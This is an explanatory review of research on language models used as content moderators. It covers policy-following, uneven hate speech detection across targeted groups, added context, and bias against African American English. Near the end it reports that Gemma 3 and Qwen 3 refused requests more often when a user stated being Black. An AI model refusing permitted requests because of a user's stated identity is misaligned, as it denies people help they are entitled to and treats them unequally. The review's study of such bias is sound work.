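*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million English sentences generated from templates. Newer models now outperform all seven. Most of the sentences were hateful, and each hateful sentence combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hostile phrase, usually adding a call to act against the group. Every group was paired with the same phrases. The systems scored each sentence from 0 to 1, and the table shows the average scores for two groups.

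| System | Hate aimed at "woke people" | Hate aimed at Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation tool | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.417 | 0.814 |

The systems score sentences in different ways, so a gap between two scores does not always mean the systems disagree about what to remove. Perspective returns a toxicity score, the moderation tools return their confidence in a violation, and the general models rated the sentences on a scale given in the prompt. The two moderation tools also seem to use different cut-offs, about 0.40 for OpenAI's and 0.63 for Mistral's.

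Different scales can't explain everything, though. OpenAI's tool gave the lowest score of the six for hate against "woke people" and the second highest for hate against Christians, while Mistral's tool treated the two groups almost alike. Many hate speech policies protect religion but not political outlook, and OpenAI's tool behaves as if it had learned such a policy in training. The systems also disagreed about positive statements about "alt-right members", which Mistral's tool scored 0.957 on average and GPT-4o scored 0. Mistral's tool apparently reacted to the group's name regardless of what the sentence said.

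Fasching and Lelkes gave the general models no definition of hate speech because they wanted to see how each model identifies it by default. Their results therefore show how much the models disagree without a written policy, but not whether a policy can resolve that disagreement.

Majumdar and colleagues came closer to testing that by comparing Llama Guard 4 with its general-purpose counterpart, Llama 4 Scout, under the same Bluesky policy. Among the posts Bluesky had moderated and on which the two models disagreed, Llama Guard 4 often passed targeted insults and profanity, although the policy explicitly defines such posts as rude. It also missed graphic media and judged several images with nudity not explicit enough to flag. Llama 4 Scout followed the policy on the insults. Rudeness between users isn't one of Llama Guard's standard categories, and the written definition apparently didn't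 make up for that.

### Changing only the group named

A model can also apply the same rule differently depending on who a sentence is about. HateCheck is useful for testing this because many of its sentences come from templates with a slot for the target. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) used 421 templates that exist in identical form for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of these templates, 325 are hateful and 96 are not.

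In September 2026, four models from Chinese developers classified the sentences: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four had a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on the whole of HateCheck. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful sentences that a model catches and the share of harmless ones that it clears. By that measure, any of the four would look ready for use.

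Wang and Song then compared each group with the other six on the same templates. For hateful sentences about women, the calculation is:

excess misses = average over templates of (miss for women − share of the other six groups missed)

A miss counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. If a model misses the version about women and one of the six others, that template contributes 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. If it misses all seven versions, the template contributes 0, because the sentence was equally hard for every group.

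| Model | Excess misses for women (percentage points) | Hateful templates where the verdict depended on the group |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 8.3 | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 4.4 | 6.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.6 | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | close to 0 | 0.9% |

Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful sentences about women, or about 10%, compared with an average of 1–2% for the other groups. This gap barely affects the overall score, because women are only one of seven groups and most of the sentences about them are easy for the model. False positives differed much less between groups once Wang and Song compared matching sentences.

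The models' rationales are a clue to the cause. Hy4 cleared "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one person, but flagged the same sentence about trans people as hatred of a group. Wang and Song found this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women and caught other versions. A rationale may not describe what caused a decision, but these show that the model's stated standard changed along with its verdict.

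Under a policy that protects women and trans people equally, a sentence that counts as a personal insult when it names one group should also count as one when it names the other. Hy4's reading does have some merit, because people probably say "women like you" in personal quarrels more often than "trans people like you", and a model trained on ordinary writing could have learned the difference.

Wang and Song next added HateCheck's own definition of hate speech to the prompt, which should have helped because it lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gap for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but both changes could be due to chance. The test was too small to rule out a useful improvement, especially for DeepSeek, but some gap clearly remained. Even with the definition, DeepSeek labelled "I really am just going to murder that woman" as not hateful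 because it treated the sentence as a threat to an individual. It labelled the same threat as hateful for each of the other six groups. On the neighbourhood forum, a model that applied line 3 correctly would remove the post as a threat, whether or not it was hateful.

The definition raised Hy4's excess misses for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points. HateCheck includes immigrants among its targets, but its definition mentions only national or ethnic origin. Hy4 missed 13 sentences that it had caught before, on the ground that the definition didn't list immigrants. Since the model was arguably following the text, these new errors came from a defective rule, while those about women look more like misreading.

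All four models come from Chinese companies, the sentences are short and artificial, and Wang and Song tried only one definition. MiniMax's result shows that the gap isn't inevitable. A platform would have to test its own model and policy to find out whether it has the problem.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Written reasoning is the easiest remedy to try, since many models already offer it. It raised Qwen3-4B's flip rate from 64% to 82%, and the share of texts that got the same verdict in every order from about 80% to 89%. The model still kept 18 of every 100 flags after the rule behind them was removed.

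Reasoning before answering isn't enough to produce this result. GuardReasoner-3B reasons first too, and it was the least consistent model in the reordering test. Its developers trained it on a large set of worked safety judgments, and it may have learned to reason about harm in general instead of the rules it is given. gpt-oss-safeguard also reasons first, but its benchmark scores don't show which kind of reasoning it does, because they don't isolate the effect of a single rule.

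Reasoning is also slow. In Li and colleagues' tests on GuardSet-X, Qwen3-4B took about a quarter of a second per text without reasoning and almost ten seconds with it. To get most of the benefit in less time, they trained their own model, LPG-4B, to do its intermediate steps in internal numerical states instead of words. It averaged about three quarters of a second across the two benchmarks, but it leaves no written reasoning for anyone reviewing a decision to read.

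### Training on altered policies

Another approach is to train the model on examples it can't reliably label correctly without using the policy. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a 9-billion-parameter model from Zentropi that was trained on the same text paired with contradictory policies. One hate speech policy might forbid even mild slights against many groups, while another forbids only violent threats against a few. A mild slight then violates the policy in one training example and is allowed in another. A model that judges only by how hateful the text seems will get one of the two wrong.

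For each of seven subjects, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales, the team wrote a policy of medium strictness and four stricter or looser versions. For some subjects they also made small edits, such as removing one protected group from the list. This gave them roughly 15 to 25 policies from each starting point.

The method only works if every policy gives a clear answer. To find unclear passages, the team had a language model paraphrase each policy. A tool based on GPT-4 then labelled the same texts under both versions, and people reviewed the texts on which the labels differed. The team revised the policy until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. Palla and colleagues treated sensitivity to wording as a fault in the model, but this team used it to find vague sentences in the policy.

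| Test | CoPE F1 | GPT-4o F1 | Llama Guard 3 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, team's own test | 91% | 87% | 74% |
| Hate speech, public Ethos dataset | 84% | 84% | 83% |
| Sexual content, team's own test | 89% | 82% | 60% |
| Self-harm, team's own test | 88% | 88% | 73% |
| Harassment, team's own test | 73% | 30% | not published |

CoPE matched or beat GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, on texts and policy variants it hadn't seen in training. But the same team wrote the test and training policies using the same process, which gave CoPE an advantage. On Ethos, a dataset from outside the company, the lead disappeared, and even Llama Guard 3 came within a point. Ethos may be a poor test of policy-following, since a model with an ordinary idea of hate speech can do well on it. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't report a flip rate, which would have been a more direct test.

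To keep its policies clear, the CoPE team left out any criterion that depends on facts outside the text or on the author's intentions. Line 2 of the forum's policy, which allows people to quote an insult "in order to report or criticise it", would probably not qualify. CoPE's evidence therefore covers the rules that are easiest to apply and omits many of the cases where context matters most. The team tested the model only in English and did not check whether it treats different groups equally.

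*AdaGuard* applies a similar idea mainly to the actions of AI agents, such as sending a file or changing a record. Some of its training examples change only a permission or exception in the policy, and others change only the agent's action. The developers also varied the order of the rules, and the model has to list every rule the agent broke. The table gives its accuracy on the developers' own test and on DynaBench, alongside the accuracy of DynaGuard-8B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model.

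| Model | *AdaGuard*'s own test | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |

Each specialised model does best on the test that resembles its training data. AdaGuard-8B is far ahead on its own test but behind both of the others on DynaBench, where DynaGuard-8B has the advantage of training on similar examples. GPT-5.2 has no such advantage and still comes out ahead there. AdaGuard's developers didn't test how much the altered policies contributed by training without them, so even the gain on their own test might have other causes.

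The image study by Piao and colleagues shows why the range of policies in training matters. When they trained a model on labelled examples from only the most permissive policy, it learned to call every image safe. It scored 100% on that policy and an F1 of 0 on the other four. They then tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for producing correct answers. This avoided the collapse but taught the model little: its accuracy on the permissive policy rose only from 47% to 50%. Their best model, trained on edited image pairs, averaged 49.4% across the five policies, compared with 48.7% for the general model they started from.

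### Verdicts that name a rule

Developers could also require a moderation model to say which rule a post breaks. In principle, this should help when a rule is deleted from the policy, because the model could no longer cite it. Li and colleagues built LPG-4B to do this. It answers either "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the numbers of the violated rules.

Li and colleagues tested LPG-4B on a harder version of DynaBench, in which they shuffled the rules for half the texts and deleted the violated rules for 30% of the unsafe ones. LPG-4B was right on 72.19% of the texts and DynaGuard-8B on 71.82%, a difference of two texts out of 543. LPG-4B did much better on GuardSet-X, at 96.9% compared with 81.7%, but its training data included thousands of other examples from that benchmark. They don't give LPG-4B's own flip rate, and they didn't test the same model without the requirement to cite a rule.

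The order of the output may limit the benefit of requiring a citation. LPG-4B produces the word "unsafe" before the rule number, so the citation can't change the verdict. ShieldGemma's explanations have the same weakness. Requiring a citation can still influence what the model learns in training, but the model can give a verdict without finding a rule first.

A model can also reach the right verdict but cite the wrong rule. On *AdaGuard*'s test, GPT-5.2 gave the correct verdict 76.1% of the time but the correct list of rules only 52.7% of the time, so in nearly a quarter of all cases its verdict was right but its list was wrong or incomplete. On DynaBench the two figures were almost the same, at 83.1% and 82.9%, so the problem depends heavily on the policies and texts. When the citation is wrong, the platform tells a user that they broke a rule they did not break, though the user and a reviewer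 can at least check the specific rule cited.

### Replacing the policy with past decisions

*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes removing the policy from the model's input. Its system, CaseLaw, stores labeled past cases and compares each new post with them. Every stored case that is similar enough counts as one vote for its label, and no language model judges the post after that. A platform changes the policy by relabeling the stored cases.

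A system that decides by counting the votes of similar past cases has no policy text, so punctuation and rule order can't affect it. But a platform that drops a rule has to find and relabel every stored case that depended on it, and any case it overlooks will still count toward the old decision. A post that quotes an insult shares most of its words with the insult itself, so the system could easily flag it. When Majumdar and colleagues gave language models the past decisions most similar to each new post, the models flagged too many posts. CaseLaw counts votes instead of asking a model to interpret the cases, so it might not flag too many, but it would need testing on posts where a few words reverse the meaning.

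## What the model is told about the post

A model can follow a policy exactly and still fail to recognize that "Nice to see you again today" came from a stalker if its input leaves out the sender's earlier messages. Someone has to decide whether to include those messages.

### What a decision may need

| Information | Does the platform have it? | Can a moderator trust it? | Privacy and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
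| The thread and original post | Usually, unless someone deleted part of it | Yes, as a record of what people wrote | Each extra comment makes the input longer and more expensive |
| Images, video and sound | Yes | They may be old, edited or wrongly captioned | They cost more to process than text |
| Who the speaker is | Rarely, beyond a profile | Anyone can claim an identity | Guessing someone's race or religion is intrusive |
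| What the speaker posted before | Yes, for the same account | Mostly, but people change accounts | Someone has to search a person's old posts or private messages |
| The community's norms | Written rules, yes; unwritten ones only through past decisions | Past decisions can be inconsistent or out of date | Someone has to keep the record current |
| Current events | No, it has to look elsewhere | Early reports are often wrong | Searching slows down each decision |

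A platform may have relevant information that it doesn't show to whoever moderates a post. Reddit stores each account's posts, but according to *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (2025), its moderation queue includes very little of this history, and some moderators leave the queue to look it up. An LLM moderator that receives only the queue's contents can't look up the history unless someone gives it the tools.

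An account's history can change a verdict in either direction. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) tests AI agents that can browse a site before they moderate a post. In one Reddit case, a request for advice looks generic until seven weeks of the user's comments show an active bankruptcy, which makes the post harmful. In another, a user's posts across several communities look like spam, but the user is legitimately promoting an open-source project.

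A transcript leaves out tone of voice, which can make the same words neutral or abusive. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Sorry, I cannot do it for you". It also describes an experiment on short recorded conversations in which the best text-only model was right 88% of the time, and a model that also used the sound was right 92%.

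### One comment with more and more context

In December 2020, someone in Reddit's Santa Monica community wrote, "You must work for Dell." On its own, this could be a guess about somebody's job, and most moderators would leave it up.

The comment was a reply to a user who had defended the redevelopment of a local hotel by saying that hotels bring in customers and tax revenue. The writer went on to accuse a man named Dell of avoiding taxes on the hotel. Read with the parent comment, the sentence suggests that the other user is defending the hotel because Dell pays them. Even with this context, a moderator with only a general rule about respecting other users might let the remark pass as a mild dig.

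The community also has a rule against accusing people, without proof, of being paid shills just because they disagree, and the comment violates it. Giving the model this rule fixes a defect in the general rule, which a moderator could apply correctly and still allow the accusations this community wanted to stop.

A model can still misread a comment when it has the whole thread and all the community's rules. Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *PluRule*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the thread and all seven community rules. It chose the general rule about respect, and its rationale cited the end of the comment, where the writer calls Dell a "right wing a-hole". But the writer aimed that insult at Dell, not at another member. The comment would have been removed anyway, but for the wrong reason. Two moderators with all this information might also disagree about whether the sentence is a real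 accusation or just sarcasm.

### Adding the thread

An early experiment suggested that adding just the parent comment could make a large difference. Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023), in *Watch Your Language*, gave GPT-3.5 the rules of 95 Reddit communities and compared its decisions with those of human moderators. They collected 8,859 of its mistakes on recent comments, 4,131 of them on replies. When they added the parent comment and asked again, GPT-3.5 corrected 35% of the mistakes on replies. It corrected 40% of the false positives but only 6% of the false negatives.

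However, the researchers re-tested only the mistakes, so they could not count the correct decisions that adding the parent comment might have made wrong. GPT-3.5 had been right on about 90% of the recent comments. At that rate, it would make 100 mistakes in 1,000 comments, and correcting 35% of them would fix 35. If the added context also reversed 4% of the 900 correct decisions, it would introduce 36 new mistakes.

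The human decisions were not always reliable either. Two reviewers examined GPT-3.5's apparent mistakes in r/worldnews and agreed with the model on 48% of the false positives. Some of the "corrections" may therefore have made the model agree with a moderator who had missed a violation.

*PluRule* measures gains and losses together. Its test set contains 2,834 pairs of comments from 1,989 Reddit communities. Both comments in a pair come from the same discussion. A moderator had publicly said that one broke a rule, and no moderator had acted on the other. The model has to name the broken rule or answer that no rule was broken. A model that always answered that no rule was broken would score 50%. Kachwala and colleagues supplied the community's description and rules every time and added the rest of the context step by step.

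| Information supplied | GPT-5.2: all comments | GPT-5.2: violations | GPT-5.2: permitted comments | Qwen3-VL-4B: all comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and comment | 55.0% | 40.9% | 69.2% | 49.6% |
| + earlier comments in the thread | 56.2% | 42.8% | 69.7% | 49.2% |
| + original post | 57.3% | 42.2% | 72.4% | 48.3% |
| + labels showing who wrote what | 57.7% | 43.3% | 72.1% | 48.9% |
| + images | 57.6% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 48.4% |

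GPT-5.2 gained at most 2.7 points, which eliminated about 6% of its original errors. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, got slightly worse, apparently because the full context made it more likely to flag comments whether or not they broke the rules. It identified 32.6% of violations, up from 24.1%, but cleared only 64.3% of permitted comments, down from 75.1%.

The test makes it hard for context to help. Kachwala and colleagues chose pairs that shared as much of the thread as possible, so a model gains nothing by noticing that a discussion is heated. Some of the labels are probably wrong. A comment labeled as permitted might be a violation that no moderator noticed, and the team matched comments from before March 2023 to the rules in force in November 2025. Even so, a model that used the thread well should have gained more than this.

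A short summary can help more when the comments make little sense without it. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) tested models on 4,500 comments in Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian from YouTube and TikTok. Adding a two-sentence description of the video raised recall by 0.12 on average and F1 by up to 0.10. The human-written descriptions sometimes missed subjects that came up in the comments.

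### Telling the model about the speaker

The verdict can depend on who is speaking, as with a reclaimed slur. Davidson (2025), in *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, varied the slurs and the apparent identity of the user in simulated posts, and compared several models with 1,854 people. The models took identity into account, and some responded especially strongly to visual cues, which are easy to fake. Prompting could increase the models' sensitivity to context but not eliminate it. A platform that wants identity to make no difference would do better to leave it out of the input than to tell the model to ignore it.

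Information about a person can prejudice the model too. *Words Like Knives* (2025) asked three models how problematic a message was, first on its own, then with the full conversation, and then with a backstory about the relationship as well. The conversation improved all three models' judgments, but adding the backstory did not improve them significantly further. When the backstory portrayed a character negatively, Llama and Gemini rated that character's messages as more problematic than people did. Similarly, a moderation model that sees a user's record of violations could remove that user's harmless posts.

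Telling the model about the reader can have a similar effect. Kath and colleagues describe a study that gave GPT-3.5 Turbo information about the psychological traits of the person reading a message. This improved F1 by 1.5 to 4.4%, but the model reversed its classification in up to 9% of cases when the message was profane and the traits suggested a reader who would not mind.

### Local norms and past decisions

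GPT-5.2's results on *PluRule* depended on the type of rule. With the full context, it was right 69% of the time on civility rules and 63% on rules about self-promotion, which many communities share. It scored 47% on rules requiring evidence, 44% on relevance and 43% on low-effort comments, all worse than always answering that no rule was broken. GPT-3.5 had a similar weakness in 2023, with 82% accuracy on r/movies but only 38% on r/askscience and 42% on r/AskHistorians, where moderators often need expert knowledge.

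A rule against "low-effort" comments does not specify how much effort is enough. Moderators learn that standard from one another and from earlier cases, so a model can have the complete written policy and still lack it. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) tries to recover such hidden criteria from past moderation decisions. Reddit already faces this problem, since its new Rules Hub uses AI to judge whether posts violate the "intent" of a community's rules. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) reports that Reddit had tested the hub in more than 700 communities by August.

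One remedy is to retrieve similar past decisions and add them to the written rules. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested this on Jev and Laya, two models that read ordinary language but return a choice and a probability instead of text. Each model received the full list of rules, with or without the five most similar past cases. The table shows how often each model named the right rule or correctly found no violation.

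| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, with past cases | Laya, rules only | Laya, with past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| *PluRule* test set | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Past cases helped Jev much more than the thread had helped GPT-5.2. But much of Jev's gain on Facebook's policy came from choosing the right category out of 41. Its accuracy on the simpler question of whether a sentence broke the policy at all rose only from 71.2% to 76.6%.

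Retrieving similar examples can make a model less accurate. When Laya classified tweets as offensive or not, with no written policy, adding five similar examples cut its accuracy from 74.5% to 52.9% because it flagged far more tweets. On Bluesky posts, Mazzoni and Failla found that past decisions raised Jev's accuracy from 84.0% to 86.7%, but their comparison was with no policy. This is compatible with the poor results Majumdar and colleagues got from similar past decisions, which can be better than nothing and still worse than a detailed policy.

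Retrieval also requires a record of past decisions. *Case as Judge* acknowledges that its own system depends on the accuracy, coverage, balance and freshness of its stored cases. In *PluRule*, about 40% of the test pairs come from communities with no cases in the training set, so Jev had no local decisions to draw on for those pairs. This probably partly explains why it gained 5 points on that test but 12 in the six large communities. The smallest communities, whose norms a general model is least likely to have learned, have the fewest past decisions. Any biases in past decisions can also carry over into new ones.

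Training can also help models handle unfamiliar communities. In *Asking for It*, Samory and Pamfile (2026) trained small models to pick the rule from a community's full list that best applies to a comment, and the models also worked on communities and rules they had not seen before. In *Classification is a RAG problem*, Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) handle long policies by retrieving only the relevant passages, rather than past cases. Their system was about as accurate on hate speech as leading commercial tools. Retrieving passages makes a long policy easier to use, but it cannot supply unwritten norms.

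### Recognising that a fact is missing

Looking up the history, the thread and the news for every post would be slow and expensive. A cheaper system would look up more information only when needed, but then the model has to detect that something is missing.

*RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,166 combinations of image and text. The researchers deliberately left out the audience or the purpose in 1,248 of them, and either could change the verdict. For example, a graphic picture of an injury might be acceptable in medical teaching but not as entertainment. The models first had to say whether they had enough information to decide. For the incomplete cases, the researchers then supplied different audiences and purposes and asked for a verdict on each version. The first column below averages the F1 for complete and incomplete cases, so random guessing would score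 about 50.

| | Recognised whether information was missing (F1) | Right on every version of a case |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 88.9 | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 64.5 | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.6 | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.7 | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.6 | 28.5% |

GPT-5.4 scored close to chance, and the small Qwen model did better than all three large ones. Spelling out the individual rules and how they interact raised most models' scores slightly but lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.8 points. The second column shows that models often still failed after being given the missing fact, because they misread the case.

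A model's stated confidence could serve as a rougher signal. In the six large Reddit communities, Jev was at least 80% confident in 45% of its decisions and was right on 79.5% of those, compared with 65.1% overall. A platform could send the less confident decisions to a person or look up more context for them. This would not work with Laya, which reached that confidence in only 2% of its decisions and was wrong on half of those.

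### Does judging harm require unlimited knowledge?

Any fact about the world might change what a post means, from a private joke to this morning's news. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that words mean different things in different communities, and that moderators work out those meanings by discussing hard cases and hearing appeals. A language model reflects how people used language in the past, so they think it should assist this process and not replace it. Their argument is more modest than the claim that no moderator, human or machine, could judge harm reliably without knowing everything.

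A fact that could matter in principle usually doesn't matter to the case at hand, so the sweeping version is wrong. Judging the Santa Monica comment required one earlier comment and one local rule. Human moderators also have limited knowledge, and they seem to settle most cases. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 mostly political or controversial Reddit communities and found that moderators had taken conflicting actions in about one case in seven. Almost half of those disputes involved an automated moderator. The other cases were not necessarily easy, since a case also counts as undisputed if only one moderator looked at it.

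Neumann and colleagues' argument is harder to dismiss when a meaning is new or local. A meme can take on a new meaning after a model's training ends. *MemeTrace* (2026) describes an agent that searches the web for a meme's current meaning and checks the sources it finds. Searching helps once someone has explained the meme online, but not in the first hours of a joke that only one community understands.

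Alipour and colleagues also gave six models a comment along with the community's name, description and rules, and asked whether to approve or remove the comment. The best model, Llama 70B, had an average F1 of 0.61 on undisputed cases that only people had handled. Where human moderators had disagreed, it scored 0.51, which is about what guessing would score. Disagreement may not fully explain the lower score, because the model also scored about 0.51 on undisputed cases that involved a bot. The model wasn't given the threads, and almost 40% of the comments in the logs were there because moderators had put a whole thread under review. The reason for removing such a comment may not appear in the comment itself, so supplying the thread could still settle some of these cases.

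More context would not settle all of the disputed cases. Trolling accounts for almost 10% of the disputed cases with a stated reason, compared with 5% of the undisputed ones, and a troll's intention may not be recorded anywhere. In other cases the platform has the deciding fact but may choose not to use it, as with the stalker's private messages. Moderators can also disagree when they all have the same facts. When one human moderator reversed another, the second had on average been in the role 51 days longer, but seniority alone does not show who was right.

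## Dialect and reclaimed slurs

Many Black Americans speak African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. In AAE, "he be working" describes a habit and "ain't nobody" is an ordinary negative. Neither phrase is offensive, but older classifiers flagged posts in AAE more often than other posts. Reclaimed slurs are a harder problem because members of the targeted group use them among themselves with pride or affection, but the words are still slurs, and a policy may forbid them by name.

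### How classifiers came to penalise dialect

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that tweets in African American English (AAE) were more likely than others to be labelled "offensive". *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) links this kind of bias to annotators who lack the social context of a post, and notes that people who don't speak AAE often hear it as obscene. A classifier trained on such labels learns to treat features of AAE as signs of offence. Because the classifier is reproducing its labels accurately, more training on the same labels can't correct the bias.

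A classifier can also learn the bias when its training data contains too little AAE. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, trained a small classifier to screen requests to an image generator. When every training example was in standard American English, its false positive rate on five other dialects, including AAE, differed from its rate on standard English by an average of 11.5 points. When about 40 of the 4,150 examples (1%) were in dialect, the gap fell below 0.2 points. This was an easy case, because each dialect example kept the label of the standard version it came from. If annotators have wrongly labelled the AAE posts in a dataset, adding more of those posts could make the bias worse.

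An LLM moderator can apply a new rule without such labels, but it learned what words imply from earlier training data, in which AAE is scarce. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites an estimate that AAE makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because automated toxicity filters remove it.

How much a written policy helps probably depends on its criteria. Suppose a member of the neighbourhood forum writes, "Ain't nobody on this bus got manners." The post doesn't mention anyone's nationality, ethnicity or religion, and it threatens nobody, so a model applying the forum's three-line policy has little room to penalize the writer for using dialect. A rule against "disrespectful" posts would give the model much more room to do so.

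### Direct tests on AAE

Kim and colleagues' main experiment provides the most direct comparison. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless image requests from standard English into AAE and four other dialects, then ran three text filters on every version. NSFW-T is a small trained classifier, LatentGuard compares a request with a list of harmful concepts, and OpenAI's moderation tool applies the company's own fixed categories.

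| Filter | Harmless requests flagged: standard | Harmless requests flagged: AAE | Harmful requests caught: standard | Harmful requests caught: AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | 15.6% | 32.4% | 71.6% | 88.1% |
| LatentGuard | 3.8% | 8.1% | 37.3% | 52.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.2% | 0.1% | 30.0% | 26.9% |

NSFW-T's false positive rate doubled on requests in AAE. One request described a photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it. NSFW-T scored the standard version 0.07 and the AAE version 0.69, above its threshold of 0.5. OpenAI's tool almost never flagged a harmless request in either variety, but it missed slightly more of the harmful ones in AAE, which gives AAE speakers a little less protection.

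Unfamiliar spelling doesn't explain the NSFW-T result. Kim and colleagues also added random typos to the standard requests until, by a standard measure of similarity, they differed from the originals about as much as the AAE versions did. The typos barely changed NSFW-T's false positive rate. Not every non-standard dialect raised the rate. Chicano English raised it by 28 points, Indian English made no difference, and Jamaican English lowered it by 7.5 points.

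None of these filters works from a platform's policy, and requests for pictures differ from social media posts. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) came closer to policy-as-prompt by giving three small language models a written rubric for scoring toxicity from 1 to 5. The models were tested on statements in standard English and ten artificially generated dialects. Accuracy on a dialect differed from accuracy on standard English by only 2 to 4 points on average.

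An average over ten dialects can hide a larger gap for one of them. Accuracy also counts both kinds of error together, so a model could wrongly flag more harmless statements in a dialect, catch more of the harmful ones, and end up with the same accuracy. All three models were also poor moderators overall, agreeing with the human scores less than half the time across all the languages in the study.

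In a larger study, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 language models the same sentences in AAE and in standard English. Eighteen rated the AAE version more toxic, and all 19 rated it angrier and less professional. These counts don't measure how often AAE posts would be flagged, because a higher toxicity rating leads to removal only if it takes the post over a threshold.

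The direct evidence is therefore limited. These studies don't measure how often an LLM moderator using a platform's own policy wrongly flags AAE posts, compared with the same posts in standard English. A platform could measure this by pairing permitted posts with versions that AAE speakers have written or checked.

### Indirect evidence of dialect prejudice

Much more research examines what language models associate with AAE. The best-known study is by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who adapted the matched guise, a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge the same message in different accents or languages. They gave models pairs of tweets in AAE and standard English and asked about the people who wrote them. As Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) recount in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, the models, which included GPT-4,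 linked the AAE tweets with negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and more criminality. The models' associations were more favourable when the prompt named the writer's race, so Hofmann and colleagues called the prejudice covert. Training on human feedback widened the gap between the models' associations with dialect and their associations with stated race.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found the same prejudice in ten more recent open models. They asked the models to describe a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, and compared how likely each adjective was after the two versions of a sentence:

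q(adjective) = score(adjective | AAE) − score(adjective | standard English)

The score is the logarithm of the adjective's probability, adjusted for length. If a one-token word such as "risky" scores −6.0 after the AAE sentence and −6.4 after the standard one, q is 0.4, and the model is about 1.5 times as likely to produce "risky" after the AAE sentence. All ten models tended to associate AAE with negative adjectives.

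Both studies took their sentences from the same collection of paired tweets. Crowdworkers wrote the standard versions under instructions to fix punctuation, expand acronyms and remove emoticons, and they often removed swear words without being asked to. Harvey and colleagues found that in over 10% of pairs, the AAE tweet contained more swear words than its counterpart. Some of the measured prejudice may therefore be a reaction to swearing or informality, and the second study can't rule this out for the first because it used the same collection.

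Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training so that it learns to produce the ones people prefer. They measured how often each model gave the higher score to the better of two answers. After they translated the texts into AAE using a rule-based method, accuracy fell by about 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

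All 17 also gave standard English answers higher scores than the machine-made AAE versions. But on pairs of texts written by people, only six scored the standard version higher on average. The models may have been reacting partly to unnatural AAE, since speakers rated one translation method only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Kim and colleagues' machine-translated requests may have the same problem. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) avoids part of it by starting from 17,479 real AAE tweets and translating them into standard English. Six open models gave the two versions different sentiment labels (positive, negative or neutral) in 15% to 53% of pairs.

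This indirect evidence doesn't establish a flagging rate. Suppose AAE shifts a guard model towards "Yes, this violates the policy" by 0.4 on the logit scale that ShieldGemma uses, and a moderator flags posts at a threshold of 0.5. A harmless post that scored 0.05 in standard English would score about 0.07 in AAE and stay up, but one that scored 0.45 would score about 0.55 and be flagged. The number of extra removals therefore depends on how many harmless AAE posts score just below the threshold in standard English, which tests of adjectives, sentiment or preferred answers don't measure.

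Prejudice against a dialect doesn't always make a model stricter. Haq and Saldías compared two ways of revealing a user's identity to Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. When the user stated "I'm Black Male", the models refused requests more often. When the user wrote the instruction in AAE instead, refusals fell almost to zero, but answers on politics and religion became more negative in tone. Haq and Saldías suggest that safety training responds mainly to explicit words for identity. Their study measured refusals, though, and refusing a request is not the same as moderating a post.

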